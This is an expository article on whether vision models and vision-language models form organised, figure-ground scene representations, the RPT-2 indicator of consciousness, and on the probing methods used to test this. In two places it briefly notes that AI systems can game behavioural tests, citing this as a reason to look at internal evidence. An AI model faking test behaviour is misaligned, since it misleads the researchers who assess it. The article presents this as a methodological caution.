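# Organised object and spatial representations as a test of perceptual processing in vision models

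## The criterion and the models it is applied to

Perceptual organisation arranges detected features into objects, backgrounds and a layout in space. Vision scientists distinguish it from feature extraction, which detects properties such as edges, colours, textures or categories without determining which of them belong together. *Consciousness in Artificial Intelligence* (Butlin, Long and colleagues, 2023) makes organised perception one of its criteria for judging whether an AI system might be conscious. Researchers can test a model for organised perception without taking a view on consciousness, because the criterion concerns what the model's internal state contains.

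In a photograph of a desk, a white mug stands in front of a blue book and hides the middle of the book's lower edge. A system that represents only features could register white, blue, a curved contour, two short stretches of straight edge, and even the categories "mug" and "book", each with a rough position. These features would not determine whether the two stretches of edge belong to one book or two, whether the curved contour is the side of the mug or a notch in the book, or which colour goes with which category. An organised representation is an internal state that keeps a scene's objects apart, keeps each object's features together and places the objects in space. Here it would assign the white surface and the curved contour to the mug and represent the book as continuing behind it. A system with either kind of internal state could correctly label the photograph "mug, book", so the label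 does not reveal which kind produced it.

### Recurrent processing theory

The criterion comes from recurrent processing theory, the neuroscientist Victor Lamme's account of conscious vision. The brain's visual areas form a hierarchy, in which lower areas respond to small local features such as the orientation of a line, and higher areas respond to complex shapes and faces. When a stimulus appears, activity first travels up this hierarchy in a feedforward sweep. Lamme (2020) argues in *Visual Functions Generating Conscious Seeing* that this sweep extracts the localised features and categories of the scene whether or not the viewer consciously sees anything. If the stimulus is strong or salient enough, higher areas then send signals back to lower ones. This feedback, called recurrent processing, groups features and separates figure from ground, producing an organised scene. Lamme holds that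 conscious seeing comes with this second phase and needs neither attention nor the prefrontal cortex.

Some of the evidence comes from recordings in the primary visual cortex of monkeys shown a textured square on a textured background, where the two differ only in the orientation of their line segments. A line segment evokes the same initial response whether it lies in the square or in the background, but slightly later, responses to the square rise above responses to the background. Anaesthesia abolishes this later difference but not the initial response, and Lamme reports the same pattern when the figure is not seen. He grants that such findings are mostly correlations. They show that organisation and conscious sight occur together, but not whether one generates the other.

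### The two indicators

Butlin, Long and their co-authors surveyed several theories of consciousness, without setting out to defend Lamme's, and drew from them a list of 14 "indicator properties" to look for in a machine. Their working hypothesis was computational functionalism, the thesis that performing the right kind of computation is necessary and sufficient for consciousness. They set no threshold for the number of properties a system must have, but they consider a system with more of them a better candidate for consciousness.

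Butlin and colleagues take two entries from recurrent processing theory, both about "input modules", the parts of a system that process incoming sensory data. RPT-1 is "Input modules using algorithmic recurrence", and RPT-2, the criterion at issue here, is "Input modules generating organised, integrated perceptual representations". They explain that these representations should be of coherent scenes, with "figure-ground segregation and the representation of objects in spatial relations". In the desk photograph, a system would segregate figure from ground by treating the mug as figure and whatever lies behind it as ground, and would represent a spatial relation by representing that the mug stands in front of the book.

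Neurons in the brain often receive input that their own earlier output has influenced, because connections loop back. Butlin and colleagues call this physical looping implementational recurrence. A network without physical loops can imitate any finite run of such a loop by stacking layers that share weights, the adjustable numbers that determine what a layer computes, so that the same operations act again on their own results. Butlin and colleagues call this algorithmic recurrence. They chose it for RPT-1 because standard AI simulates its neurons in software rather than giving each one its own physical component. Lamme told them that his theory is compatible with this weaker reading. He also suggested a biological reading, on which the particular neural mechanism matters, but they set it aside because, if it is correct, no artificial system can be conscious.

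A table in the report describes RPT-1 and RPT-2 as "largely independent", but RPT-2 is based on an interpretation of the theory in which a system is conscious if it uses algorithmic recurrence to generate an organised scene. The indicator's wording omits the recurrence, so a purely feedforward network that represented the mug and the book as separate objects would meet RPT-2 as written but not the condition it came from.

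Later writers have weighted the two ingredients differently. *From cacophony to hierarchy*, a 2026 framework for assessing AI consciousness, gives the theory in its strict form, which predicts that purely feedforward networks will remain unconscious however powerful they become. Shiller, Duffy and colleagues (2026), in *Initial results of the Digital Consciousness Model*, split the theory in two. Their "pure" version requires only feedback loops, whatever the loops process. Their "perceptual" version, modelled on the mammalian visual system, requires feedback to refine and stabilise sensory representations, and ties consciousness to perceptual organisation. Even in this version they rate recurrence as "overwhelmingly demanding" and integration as only "weakly demanding", so organisation without feedback would not meet the heavier demand.

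### The assessment of 2023 and the journal article of 2025

Butlin and colleagues found RPT-1 in many standard designs, including every recurrent neural network, and because it is so common they doubted that it adds much on its own. The evidence on RPT-2 was more mixed. Networks trained to classify objects had reached human-level recognition, but Butlin and colleagues judged that a network can do this without representing an organised scene. They cited two critical reviews from 2022 with evidence that such classifiers respond more to local shapes and textures than to global shape, and tend to ignore how the parts of an object relate. On that evidence, a classifier does roughly what Lamme assigns to the feedforward sweep and no more.

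Three other systems came closer. PredNet predicts the next frame of a video, MONet picks out the objects in a picture one after another and reconstructs them, and the Object Scene Representation Transformer predicts how a scene would look from a new angle. The argument for PredNet and the Object Scene Representation Transformer is that a network seems to need to represent a scene as objects in space to predict a new frame or view. That is plausible, but networks often solve tasks in ways their designers did not foresee. The report does cite one observation from inside PredNet, that some units respond to illusory contours, but it adds that Lamme counts this illusion as inference and not as organisation. Elsewhere the report warns that a system's architecture, training and behaviour do not always settle whether it has an indicator, and that researchers may have to examine the information in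 its hidden layers. They had hardly begun to do this for RPT-2.

*Identifying indicators of consciousness in AI systems* (2025), published in *Trends in Cognitive Sciences*, gives a revised account of the method, with the philosophers Tim Bayne and David Chalmers as new co-authors. It still derives indicators from neuroscientific theories and uses them to adjust one's credence that a given system is conscious. Its abstract allows for future theories as well as existing ones. The abstract also presents computational functionalist theories as a notable case of theories with testable implications for AI, whereas the 2023 report used computational functionalism as its working hypothesis. *ReCoN-Ipsundrum* (2026), which adds and removes a recurrent loop in a small simulated agent, takes the label RPT-1 from the 2025 article and cites its advice to include architectural and causal evidence because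 systems can game behavioural tests.

### How the models process an image

The two dominant designs for encoders, which turn images into internal vectors, are convolutional networks and vision transformers (*Efficient Universal Perception Encoder*, 2026). Both take as input a grid of pixels with three colour values each.

A convolutional network scans this grid with small filters, which are grids of weights, often three by three. At each position the network multiplies the pixel values under the filter by the weights and adds up the products. A filter with positive weights on its left side and negative weights on its right gives a large value where a bright area lies to the left of a dark one. The results form a map of where that feature occurs, and the next layer runs its own filters over the maps from the layer before. Layers usually shrink the maps, so a value in a late layer depends on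 a large part of the photograph. In a classifier, the last layer converts these values into one score per category. Reusing a filter at every position is not algorithmic recurrence, because the filter does not act on its own output.

Since the early filters are small, the network can combine the two visible stretches of the book's edge only in later layers, once the maps have shrunk enough for one value to cover both. A vision transformer removes that delay. It cuts the image into square patches and processes them as a sequence, much as a language model processes the words of a sentence. With patches 16 pixels wide, an image of 224 by 224 pixels yields 14 rows of 14, or 196 patches, and an image of 384 by 384 pixels yields 576. *Do VLMs Need Vision Transformers?* (2026) lists both sizes for the same type of encoder. The transformer converts the pixel values of each patch into a vector, called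 the patch embedding, and adds information about the patch's position.

A stack of layers then updates the embeddings. The main operation in each layer is self-attention, by which every patch collects information from every other. For patch i the layer computes three vectors from its embedding: a query qᵢ, a key kᵢ and a value vᵢ. It compares the query of patch i with the key of each patch j and turns the results into weights:

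aᵢⱼ = exp(qᵢ·kⱼ / √d) / Σₘ exp(qᵢ·kₘ / √d)

Here d is the length of the query and key vectors, and the division makes the weights of patch i add up to 1. The layer then computes Σⱼ aᵢⱼvⱼ, applies a further linear step, and adds the result to the embedding of patch i. Each layer runs several of these computations, called heads, in parallel, each with its own weights. A small network then processes each embedding separately before the next layer begins. Many models also have an extra vector, the CLS token, which does not correspond to any patch and is used as a summary of the whole image.

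A patch on the left stretch of the book's edge can therefore draw on the right stretch in the first layer. The formula does not require this. Whether patches of one object give each other large attention weights depends on how training has shaped the queries and keys. Each embedding starts from a known square of the image, so experimenters can compare it directly with an image region. *Where To Look?* (2026) gives this as a reason for starting with such encoders. In the standard design, each layer has its own weights, so a single pass through the network lacks algorithmic recurrence. An organised representation in such a model would be relevant to RPT-2, but the model would still not meet RPT-1.

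### What the models learn to do

Training adjusts the weights step by step to reduce an error defined by the training objective. Four kinds of objective recur in the experiments on organised representation.

In the oldest of these training methods, people label each training image with a category, and the network learns to give that category the highest score. If the desk photograph is labelled "mug", training rewards any internal state that leads the network to score "mug" highest, whether or not that state is organised.

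The DINO family of models is trained by self-distillation, which needs no labels. Two versions of the same network, a student and a teacher, receive different crops of one image, and the student learns to match the teacher's output. The teacher's weights are a slowly moving average of the student's. DINOv2 was trained this way on about 142 million curated images, according to *Revisiting Model Stitching In the Foundation Model Era* (2026). Its successor, DINOv3, adds a step that keeps the map of patch embeddings stable during long training.

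CLIP, which OpenAI introduced in 2021, learns from images with captions. One encoder processes the image and another the text, and training pulls the vectors of matching pairs together while pushing those of mismatched pairs apart. *Revisiting Model Stitching* reports that CLIP was trained on about 400 million pairs from the web. A model may be able to pick the right caption from many unrelated ones by detecting a mug and a book, without representing which stands in front. Google DeepMind's SigLIP (2023) also learns from image-text pairs but scores each pair separately, so the result no longer depends on how many pairs the network processes at once. SigLIP 2 adds self-distillation and masked prediction, which *The Spatial Blindspot of Vision-Language Models* (2026) credits with better localisation.

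In masked reconstruction, a masked autoencoder (MAE) receives only a minority of an image's patches and learns to fill in the pixels of the rest. Completing a half-hidden book requires some use of context, but the model can also reduce its error a good deal by continuing nearby colours and textures.

The four labels don't separate the models cleanly. DINOv2 also predicts masked content, and *The Spatial Blindspot* describes it only by that part of its training. Architecture also varies independently of objective. *LoRA-based Adaptation Alone Is Not Enough* (2026) lists ConvNeXt-V2, a convolutional network trained by masked autoencoding, alongside transformers trained by all the label-free methods above. The models also differ in their training data, so when DINOv2 and CLIP perform differently on a test, the objective and the choice of images are both possible causes.

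### Vision-language models and the encoders of 2026

A vision-language model takes images and text and answers in text. It consists of a vision encoder, a language model and a projector, a small network that converts the encoder's patch embeddings into vectors of the kind the language model uses for words. The language model then processes the image and question as one sequence. In *A Strong Baseline for Evaluating Vision Encoders in Multimodal Large Language Models*, Yang, Tang and colleagues (2026) built 210 such models from 70 encoders and three language models. They followed a common two-step recipe, first training only the projector, then training the projector and language model together.

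Under this recipe, the encoder finishes representing the desk before the language model is involved, but the answer to a question about the desk depends on both. If a model is asked what is in front of the book, it may reply "a mug" because the encoder represented the layout, or because its training text describes mugs in front of books much more often than behind them. Researchers who want to study the visual representation therefore have to examine the encoder itself or trace what the language model takes from it.

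The encoders in use in 2026 come largely from the image-text and self-distillation families. The open models Kimi-2.5 and Qwen-2.5-VL build on the SigLIP method, according to *Unified Pix Token And Word Token Generative Language Model* (2026), and DeepSeek-VL2 also uses a SigLIP encoder. *Foundation Models for Face Presentation Attack Detection* (2026) compares SigLIP with DINOv3 and with EVA-CLIP-8B, a version of CLIP with about eight billion weights. SigLIP and similar encoders do well when joined to a language model, but *Efficient Universal Perception Encoder* finds them often disappointing at dense prediction, which requires an answer for every location in the image. Encoders that excel at dense prediction tend to work less well with language.

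Outside researchers may not even know which encoder the newest commercial systems use. Shiller and colleagues point out that outside researchers cannot closely inspect the internals of the latest models. Tests that read or alter internal vectors require access to those internals, so independent researchers run them on models with public weights.

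## What an organised representation requires beyond extracted features

RPT-2 refers to figure-ground segregation and objects in spatial relations. To look for these inside a model, a researcher needs a more exact account of what they involve and what feature extraction leaves out. The distinction between extracting features and organising them comes from Lamme's 2020 review, which sorts the functions of human vision by whether they still operate when a person does not consciously see the stimulus.

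### Lamme's four stages

Researchers can make a stimulus invisible to different degrees. In masking, they briefly flash an image, then show a second image that disrupts perception of the first. In continuous flash suppression, changing patterns shown to one eye suppress a still image shown to the other. A stimulus is fully invisible if viewers cannot distinguish it from a blank better than chance. Often viewers report seeing nothing but still guess better than chance, and Lamme calls such a stimulus subjectively invisible. He notes that experiments seldom achieve full invisibility, so most masking results concern subjectively invisible stimuli.

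In the attentional blink, people who report one target miss another that follows shortly afterwards. They could have seen the second target if their attention had been free, whereas they cannot see a well-masked stimulus however hard they try. Lamme therefore assigns unattended stimuli to a separate stage.

| Stage | What the viewer can report | Visual functions at work, according to Lamme |
|---|---|---|
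| 1. Fully invisible | Cannot tell the stimulus from a blank | Feature extraction and categorisation |
| 2. Subjectively invisible | Reports seeing nothing, but guesses better than chance | Also interference and some inference |
| 3. Unattended | Misses a stimulus that is otherwise easy to see | Also grouping and figure-ground segregation, which complete the visual work |
| 4. Visible and attended | Sees and reports the stimulus | No further visual function; memory, decision and report use the result |

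The first stage covers everything the feedforward sweep extracts, including some combinations of features. For example, many cells respond only to a particular combination of orientation and direction of motion. These "base groupings" do not require conscious vision either.

Interference and inference begin when the extracted features affect one another. A grey patch looks lighter or darker depending on its surroundings, which is interference. In the Kanizsa triangle, three black discs with wedges cut out make people see a bright triangle whose contours are not in the image, which is inference. Lamme allows that vision may get as far as surfaces and their relative positions at this stage.

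He uses "perceptual organisation" only for combining distant features into coherent objects laid out relative to one another. His example is the textured square described earlier. To perceive it, the visual system has to group segments of similar orientation, separate the two groups, and treat one as the figure and the other as a background that continues behind it. Masking preserves the response to each line segment but removes the signal that marks the figure, whereas inattention preserves both.

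Lamme reasons that a function that runs without conscious seeing cannot be enough to produce it. He therefore rules out feature extraction and categorisation, and keeps as candidates the functions that appear only with conscious seeing. In his example, a cell that signals "face" supplies the category, but someone who sees a face sees its colour, shape, depth and motion as belonging to that face. He describes his review as simplified and acknowledges exceptions. His description of the operations is the useful part for work on artificial models, since researchers cannot use reports of seeing to sort a network's functions.

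### The binding problem

A small calculation shows why a list of features, however complete, can fail to represent a scene. Suppose that a system has one vector for each feature it detects: r for red, b for blue, s for square and c for circle. It represents a scene by adding up the vectors of all the features present:

red square and blue circle: r + s + b + c

blue square and red circle: b + s + r + c

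The order of addition makes no difference, so the two sums are identical. Later stages of processing therefore receive the same input in both cases and cannot recover which colour went with which shape. More accurate detectors for red or for squares would not help.

This is one form of the binding problem, the question of how a network can link elements flexibly when its connections change only slowly, through learning. *Capturing the objects of vision with neural networks* (Peters and Kriegeskorte, 2021) reviews the problem alongside research on how people perceive objects. In the brain, the problem arises because neurons in higher visual areas receive input from much of the visual field, so several objects activate the same population at once. The resulting confusion is called the superposition catastrophe. Under some conditions, people make a corresponding error and report illusory conjunctions,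 in which the colour of one object appears on the shape of another.

One remedy is to have a separate detector for each combination, such as "red square". But with ten colours, ten shapes, ten sizes and ten textures, a system needs 40 detectors for the single features and 10,000 for the full combinations. It also has detectors only for combinations it has already learned, whereas people can perceive new ones, such as a three-legged camel with wings.

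Multiplication offers a more economical version, known as tensor product coding. The system multiplies each object's colour vector by its shape vector and only then adds the objects together. With r = (1, 0), b = (0, 1), s = (1, 0) and c = (0, 1), each scene becomes a small table with a row for each colour and a column for each shape:

red square and blue circle: r sᵀ + b cᵀ = [1 0; 0 1]

blue square and red circle: b sᵀ + r cᵀ = [0 1; 1 0]

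The semicolon separates the rows. The two scenes now have different tables, and a later stage can find the shape of the red object by reading the red row. But two red squares give [2 0; 0 0], which records that there are two but provides no way to refer to one rather than the other. Binding features together is therefore a separate requirement from keeping individual objects apart.

In other proposals, each feature carries a tag that shows which object it belongs to. The best known is binding by synchrony, in which neurons that represent parts of one object fire together. Peters and Kriegeskorte describe it as highly debated. A system could also process the objects one after another, so that their features never mix.

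Location is another possible tag, and according to one influential theory of attention, people use it to bind features. A system that registers red and square on the left, and blue and circle on the right, can tell this scene from one with a blue square and a red circle. The feature maps of a convolutional network and the patch embeddings of a vision transformer keep location in this way, so a plain sum of features does not describe them well. It better describes the single summary vector that a network produces by averaging over all positions.

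But a representation can specify which features occur at each position without specifying which positions belong to the same object. In the desk photograph, the book appears on both sides of the mug, and some patches contain parts of both objects. New combinations of features make a harder test than familiar ones. Success with familiar combinations proves little, because a learned detector for "red square" would be the artificial counterpart of a base grouping, which Lamme counts as feature extraction.

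### Five requirements

The accounts of Lamme and of Peters and Kriegeskorte together support a working division into five requirements: segregation, grouping, individuation, relations and integration. Neither account includes such a checklist. A system can meet some of these requirements without meeting the others.

Segregation divides the image into regions and determines which are figures and which are background. The system must detect the boundary between the mug and the book and also represent it as the mug's edge, because the book continues behind the mug. Vision scientists call this assignment border ownership.

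Grouping joins the parts of an object, including parts that do not touch. Peters and Kriegeskorte describe a possible early "mosaic" stage, in which each connected visible piece forms its own group, so an object divided by something in front of it would still be in pieces. Amodal completion then joins the pieces and fills in the hidden part, which the viewer perceives as present without seeing it. Experimenters have measured this by showing people a partly covered circle and then asking whether two other shapes are identical. People answer faster when the shapes match the whole circle than when they match the visible fragment. The effect takes time to develop, which suggests it depends on recurrent processing.

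Individuation keeps objects distinct even when they share all their features. A second white mug beside the first would add nothing to a list of the features present, and a system that labels every pixel with a category would merge the two mugs if they touched. In human research, the clearest test is multiple object tracking. Viewers see several identical dots, a few of which flash. All the dots then move about, and viewers have to pick out the ones that flashed. People can usually track three or four dots, and up to eight if the dots move slowly. They can't tell the dots apart by appearance, so they must represent each one as a particular individual.

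Psychologists have proposed that the visual system opens an "object file" for each individual object, then records features such as colour and shape in it. On this view, a person can follow something as the same object before knowing what it is, and even while changing their mind about what it is. Peters and Kriegeskorte draw a related distinction between "stuff", which vision represents through summary statistics of texture and material, and "things", which it represents individually. They argue that feedforward convolutional networks lack any concept of an object and represent things as stuff.

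Relations place the individuals with respect to one another, as when the mug stands in front of the book. A depth value for every patch would not be enough, because it belongs to a position rather than an object. Similarly, in Lamme's scheme, surfaces and their relative positions may be available at stage 2, but the layout of objects is not. Relations also need not depend on categories. According to one theory that Peters and Kriegeskorte review, vision keeps pointers on a few objects and can obtain the spatial relation between two of them without any information about what they are. A system that stores two positions has the information needed to work out "left of", but RPT-2 leaves open whether it must also represent the relation explicitly, as a strict reader could insist.

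Integration combines these in one state that later processing uses. A system that segregates the mug in one layer and detects its colour in another, with nothing to connect the two results, has not integrated them. Nor is a pattern an integrated representation if an experimenter can recover the layout from it but it has no effect on what the system does.

How much a system must use an organised representation is open to argument. Peters and Kriegeskorte treat object files as the interface between perception and thought, and hold that only a few objects, selected by higher processes, get one. Lamme holds that organisation is complete before attention or memory selects anything, and that making the result available to reasoning or report is a later cognitive function. Requiring the result to be available to the whole system would therefore conflict with his theory. The weaker requirement, that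 some later stage of visual processing depend on the organised state, is compatible with both accounts.

Peters and Kriegeskorte also discuss abilities that go beyond these requirements. When a ball rolls behind a box, people continue to represent it and predict where it will reappear. Such representations are "untethered" from the current input. RPT-2 concerns coherent scenes and does not mention persistence, so a model of still images can in principle satisfy it.

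The Digital Consciousness Model, which combines expert judgements of many indicators into probabilities of consciousness, covers these requirements less fully. Its published indicators don't include perceptual organisation or figure-ground segregation. The nearest is "Feature Binding". Shiller and colleagues asked experts whether a system combines distinct features into unified representations that it can process as single units, which corresponds to part of grouping and part of integration. A system could meet this indicator with a single object in view, without having to represent two objects separately.

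### Organisation and recurrence

Whether a system without recurrence can have an organised representation depends partly on how "organised" is defined. RPT-2 does not mention recurrence, but a reader who follows the theory behind it could define "organised" to require recurrence. Under that definition, no feedforward network would have an organised representation, whatever its internal state contained.

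That definition would settle by stipulation a question that experiments can investigate. Lamme's claim that figure-ground segregation requires recurrence is a finding about brains, and it is informative only if organisation can be described independently of recurrence. The five requirements describe it this way, since each concerns the content of a state or how later processing uses it. Experiments can then test whether a feedforward network can meet them, for example by separating figures from backgrounds.

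The theoretical case for recurrence is largely about efficiency. Peters and Kriegeskorte use the set of all smooth closed contours as an example. A network of fixed filters would need a template for each shape at each size and position, and more for cases where one object partly hides another. A recurrent network can instead apply one rule of smooth continuation repeatedly, linking each edge to its neighbours. Recurrence is therefore a far more efficient solution, but not the only one, and they report that researchers have proposed both feedforward and recurrent mechanisms for grouping contours.

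Algorithmic recurrence and organised representation have different roles as evidence about consciousness. Butlin and colleagues consider systems without algorithmic recurrence significantly worse candidates for consciousness because experience of change or continuity seems to require that information about the past influence present processing. This reason does not depend on whether a system's representations are organised.

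Shiller and colleagues quantify a similar judgement. They rate each feature on support, which is how much more common it should be in conscious systems than in others, and on demandingness, which is how rare it should be in non-conscious systems. In the perceptual version of recurrent processing theory, recurrence and integration both give strong support, but recurrence is far more demanding. When these ratings are entered in the published formula at average values, finding integration would about double the odds of consciousness, while finding recurrence would multiply them by almost 29. On these ratings, however, a lack of integration counts more heavily against a system than a lack of recurrence, since it would reduce the odds to about a quarter rather than a little under half.

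The ratings need some caution because "integration" in this model means combining information from several sources or senses, which is broader than organising a visual scene. The 13 experts who judged the theories also gave the perceptual version an average plausibility of only 3.92 out of 10, with individual scores from 0 to 9.

### Illusory contours

Some artificial networks respond to the illusory contours of the Kanizsa triangle. Whether this is evidence of organisation depends on how one classifies the illusion. Butlin and colleagues read Lamme as holding that it requires only inference, and his review does discuss the triangle under inference, among the processes that begin at stage 2. His account of the evidence is less clear-cut. One study he cites found that the illusion persists under continuous flash suppression, and another found that it does not. Patients with blindsight, who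 have lost conscious vision in part of the visual field, report the illusion even when one of the three discs lies in the blind part.

In the most informative experiment, Fahrenfort and colleagues (2017) used control figures to separate the brain's response to the discs from its response to the illusory shape. Masking removed the response to the illusory shape, while the attentional blink left it intact. Lamme finds the same pattern for figure-ground segregation, so in his conclusions he lists "some inference and integration", with the Kanizsa illusion as the example, among the functions that depend on conscious seeing. The Kanizsa triangle therefore has features of both groups, and his review does not support a firm rule that it shows inference alone.

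"Responding to the illusion" can mean several things. Neurons that prefer edges in line with one another tend to have excitatory connections, so activity at two real edges can spread to a detector in the gap between them. Peters and Kriegeskorte call this associative completion. It could produce a response to a contour that is not there without representing a triangle. A person who sees the figure perceives a single bright surface in front of three discs that continue behind it. This involves border ownership, amodal completion and depth order, which are all part of organisation.

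A network with units that respond along the missing contour of a Kanizsa triangle has detected the contour, but possibly nothing more. An organised representation would also assign the contour to the triangle and represent the discs as complete.

### Organisation without awareness in people

If people organise scenes they do not consciously see, organised representations are much weaker evidence of consciousness. Lamme cites masking experiments that are evidence against this possibility, because the figure-ground signal was missing in people as well as in monkeys.

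However, the figure-ground signal persists when people fail to notice the figure because they are attending to something else, and also in tasks where they miss changes to a scene. If these people are unconscious of the figure, organisation does not need consciousness. Lamme replies that they do see it and lack only attention, access and report. He supports this by noting that masking disrupts visual processing itself, while inattention does not.

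That difference is real, but it does not settle whether an unattended figure is experienced. Global workspace theorists hold that a representation becomes conscious only when the brain makes it widely available, so they take the same recordings to show unconscious organisation. Lamme describes the debate as an apparent stalemate. Organisation therefore seems to match consciousness so closely partly because he classifies inattention as potential visibility.

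Suppression experiments pose a challenge that does not depend on how one interprets inattention. Wang and colleagues (2012), whom Lamme cites, found that a Kanizsa triangle has an advantage in breaking through suppression into awareness, and presented this as perceptual grouping without awareness. Lamme classifies the same result as inference. If Wang and colleagues are right, at least one kind of grouping occurs at stage 2, and the line between the two sets of functions falls within perceptual organisation instead of at its edge.

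The evidence for the sharper division is also narrow, because Lamme co-authored all the studies he cites to show that the figure-ground signal is lost under masking and survives inattention. The evidence that figure-ground segregation fails under masking is reasonably good, but it remains uncertain whether organisation as a whole occurs only with conscious vision. This uncertainty affects what an organised representation would imply about consciousness, but not whether a model has such a representation.

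### Very small systems

A short program can meet all five requirements in a simple enough world. Suppose it receives a grid of 16 by 16 cells containing a few coloured rectangles on a white background. It gives each coloured cell a different number, then repeatedly replaces each number with the lowest one among neighbouring cells of the same colour, until nothing changes. Every connected region now has its own number. The program then joins two regions of the same colour if their edges line up across a rectangle of another colour, and records that rectangle as being in front. It stores the objects in a table with their colours, positions and relations, and uses the table to answer questions.

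Few people would consider the program a candidate for consciousness, even though it separates figures from ground, groups parts across gaps and keeps identical rectangles distinct. It is even recurrent, since it applies the same operation repeatedly to a changing state.

One response is to restrict the criterion to richer scenes or more human-like processing. Butlin and colleagues see the appeal of such moderate readings but doubt that the evidence favours them over very strict or very liberal ones. They discuss an objection by the philosopher Jonathan Birch that research on people may show that a process is sufficient for consciousness in people, but not how much simpler the process could be and still be sufficient. Shiller and colleagues face the same difficulty and note that every perspective in their model can be satisfied in fairly trivial ways. They treat features as evidence that raises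 or lowers a probability, and they count a feature as present only if it is present to a "sufficient degree", which leaves the threshold to expert judgement.

Recurrent processing theory can also be read more narrowly, as explaining only why a creature that already meets certain background conditions sees some stimuli and not others. Butlin and colleagues find this reading reasonable, partly because it is doubtful that visual areas kept active outside a body would be conscious. On this reading, the small program is not a problem for the theory, but we can infer very little about AI from it.

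The program has an organised representation of its rectangles, but it would fail on the desk photograph, where shading changes the colour of a surface and the mug's handle encloses a piece of the book. A claim that a vision model organises scenes therefore has to specify which scenes, and evidence from varied natural images counts for more than success with coloured shapes.

### Mimicry

Butlin and colleagues look for internal properties because an AI system trained on human data can reproduce human behaviour while working in a very different way. They discuss a proposed test that uses conversation to check whether a system grasps ideas about consciousness. To guard against imitation, the test excludes human writing on the subject from the system's training data. It is unclear whether any system could have enough data to take such a test but not enough to imitate the answers. The equivalent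 worry for perception is that a vision-language model's answer about the mug and the book might come from its training text.

Butlin, Bayne and colleagues (2026) have since discussed the relation between mimicry and the indicators in *Consciousness indicators, mimicry, and internal variants*, published in *Trends in Cognitive Sciences*. Looking inside a system does not automatically remove the worry about mimicry. Training on human captions or human-drawn object outlines rewards a network for matching the products of human perception, and the network may acquire internal states that only partly resemble human ones. An experimenter who finds a pattern corresponding to "mug in front of book" could then wrongly conclude that the network performs the whole function.

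The objection is weaker for perception than for consciousness. If consciousness depends on details of the human process that the indicators leave out, a system could have every listed property and still not be conscious. But a network represents an organised scene if its internal state keeps the mug and the book separate, groups the features of each and places one in front of the other, and if later processing depends on that state. Nothing more is required, even if the network learned to do this by copying people. A superficial imitation would fail to meet one of these conditions, for instance by representing the scene incorrectly when the book is in front of the mug.

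## How a model's representation is tested

When a vision transformer processes the desk photograph, each patch embedding contains hundreds of numbers. Experimenters can read and change all of them, but no labels show which numbers relate to the mug. The methods for identifying those numbers support three different claims, which are easy to confuse.

Information is decodable if some procedure outside the model can recover it from the internal state. It is organised if the state itself separates and arranges the objects. The model uses the information if its later processing depends on it. Decodable information need not be organised. For example, a segmentation program can find the mug's outline in the photograph's pixels, but the pixels themselves are only a grid of colours. Organised information can also go unused if the layers that follow depend only on other parts of the state.

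### Behaviour on controlled images

Since a model can label the desk photograph correctly from features alone, researchers build images that keep the local features the same but change the organisation. In *I Walk the Line*, Tartaglini and Lepori (2026) drew pairs of blobs with the same random shape, colour and texture, so that a model could not tell from a patch's appearance which blob it belonged to. They also made two scrambled versions. One rotates every patch in place, which preserves its content and position but breaks the blob's outline. The other shuffles the patches of a blob among their positions. If the model performs better on the intact blobs, the continuous outline must have helped.

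They used the images to test a classifier trained on internal vectors, but the design works equally well for testing a model's own answers. Removing every cue is hard. Accuracy on the scrambled images stayed far above the 50.1% that a constant answer would have scored, so closeness and similarity still helped the classifier.

Another approach is to present the same shapes in a different arrangement. *Formalizing the Binding Problem* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment by Zhang and colleagues in which vision-language models had to describe one block of a grid of patterns. The models merged shapes from neighbouring blocks, but made far fewer such errors when the experimenters cut the grid into separate images. This suggests that the models could recognise the shapes but not keep the blocks apart.

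If an image really excludes the local cues, a correct answer shows that the system worked out the organisation, but not where or in what form. A wrong answer is harder to interpret, because the vision encoder may have represented the scene correctly and the language model may have failed to use that representation. Behavioural tests can also be gamed, and *Representational markers of consciousness* argues that internal operations are much harder to fake than behaviour.

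### Recording from single units

Neurophysiologists place an electrode next to a cell, show the animal stimuli that differ in one respect, and plot the cell's response against that difference to get a tuning curve. Research on border ownership in the brain relies on such recordings. In an artificial network, experimenters can record every unit at once, without noise, and repeat the same image as often as they like.

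Tartaglini and Lepori plotted tuning curves for attention heads. In an image of a single blob, they slid one patch of the outline along a path, so that at the midpoint it lined up with its neighbours and completed the curve. At each step they measured the attention from the neighbouring patches to the moving one. They divided this by the attention to the same patch when it was rotated and no longer continued the outline. A ratio of 8 means that the head gives the patch eight times as much attention when it continues the outline as when it is rotated.

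Some heads, mostly in the first four layers, had a curve that peaked at the midpoint. Without the rotated patch, this peak could reflect the pixels in the patch or its distance from the neighbours. Heads that scored high on blobs also tended to score high on open curves and natural objects, with an average correlation of 0.664.

A tuning curve shows a unit's responses only to the stimuli tested, so a unit that seems to detect outlines may respond to something that happened to vary with them. A network can also spread information over many units, none of which is selective on its own. And a selective unit may have no influence on later layers.

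### Probes

A probe can pick up information that is spread over many units. Researchers run labelled images through a frozen model, whose weights no longer change, and save the embeddings from one layer. They train a small classifier to predict the labels from the embeddings, then test it on images that they held back. A linear probe computes a weighted sum of the numbers in one embedding. For a question about two patches with embeddings x and y, a common choice is

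s(x, y) = xᵀWy + b

where training sets the matrix W and the number b, and a high score means "same object". Li, Salehi and colleagues (2025), in *Does Object Binding Naturally Emerge in Large Pretrained Vision Transformers?*, used a probe of this form, which they call IsSameObject.

The held-back images matter because probes memorise easily. In *Steerable but Not Decodable* (2026), a study of language models, 591 probes fitted their training data almost perfectly, but only 165 generalised to new data. The rest had memorised. How researchers divide the data also matters. *Canonical Color as a Lens into Concept Decodability in Vision Encoders* (2026) tests whether encoders represent the typical colour of an object. It trains and tests its colour probes on different classes of object, since a probe could otherwise identify the class and output the colour it had learned for that class. It also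 includes greyscale versions of the images, so that the probe cannot simply detect the colour in the picture.

A probe can succeed on new images and still provide little evidence about the model, because the probe may have learned to do the task itself. If the embeddings preserve everything in the image, a powerful enough probe with enough training data can compute anything from them that could be computed from the image, including an organisation of the scene that the model has not computed.

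Control tasks are the best-known check on this. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, studied probes that recover parts of speech from the language model ELMo. For the control task, they gave each word in the vocabulary a random tag and kept that tag wherever the word occurred. Since the tags have nothing to do with grammar, a probe can succeed only by memorising which word has which tag. Hewitt and Liang define selectivity as accuracy on the real task minus accuracy on the control task:

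| Probe | Real task | Control task | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
| One hidden layer | 97.3 | 92.8 | 4.5 |

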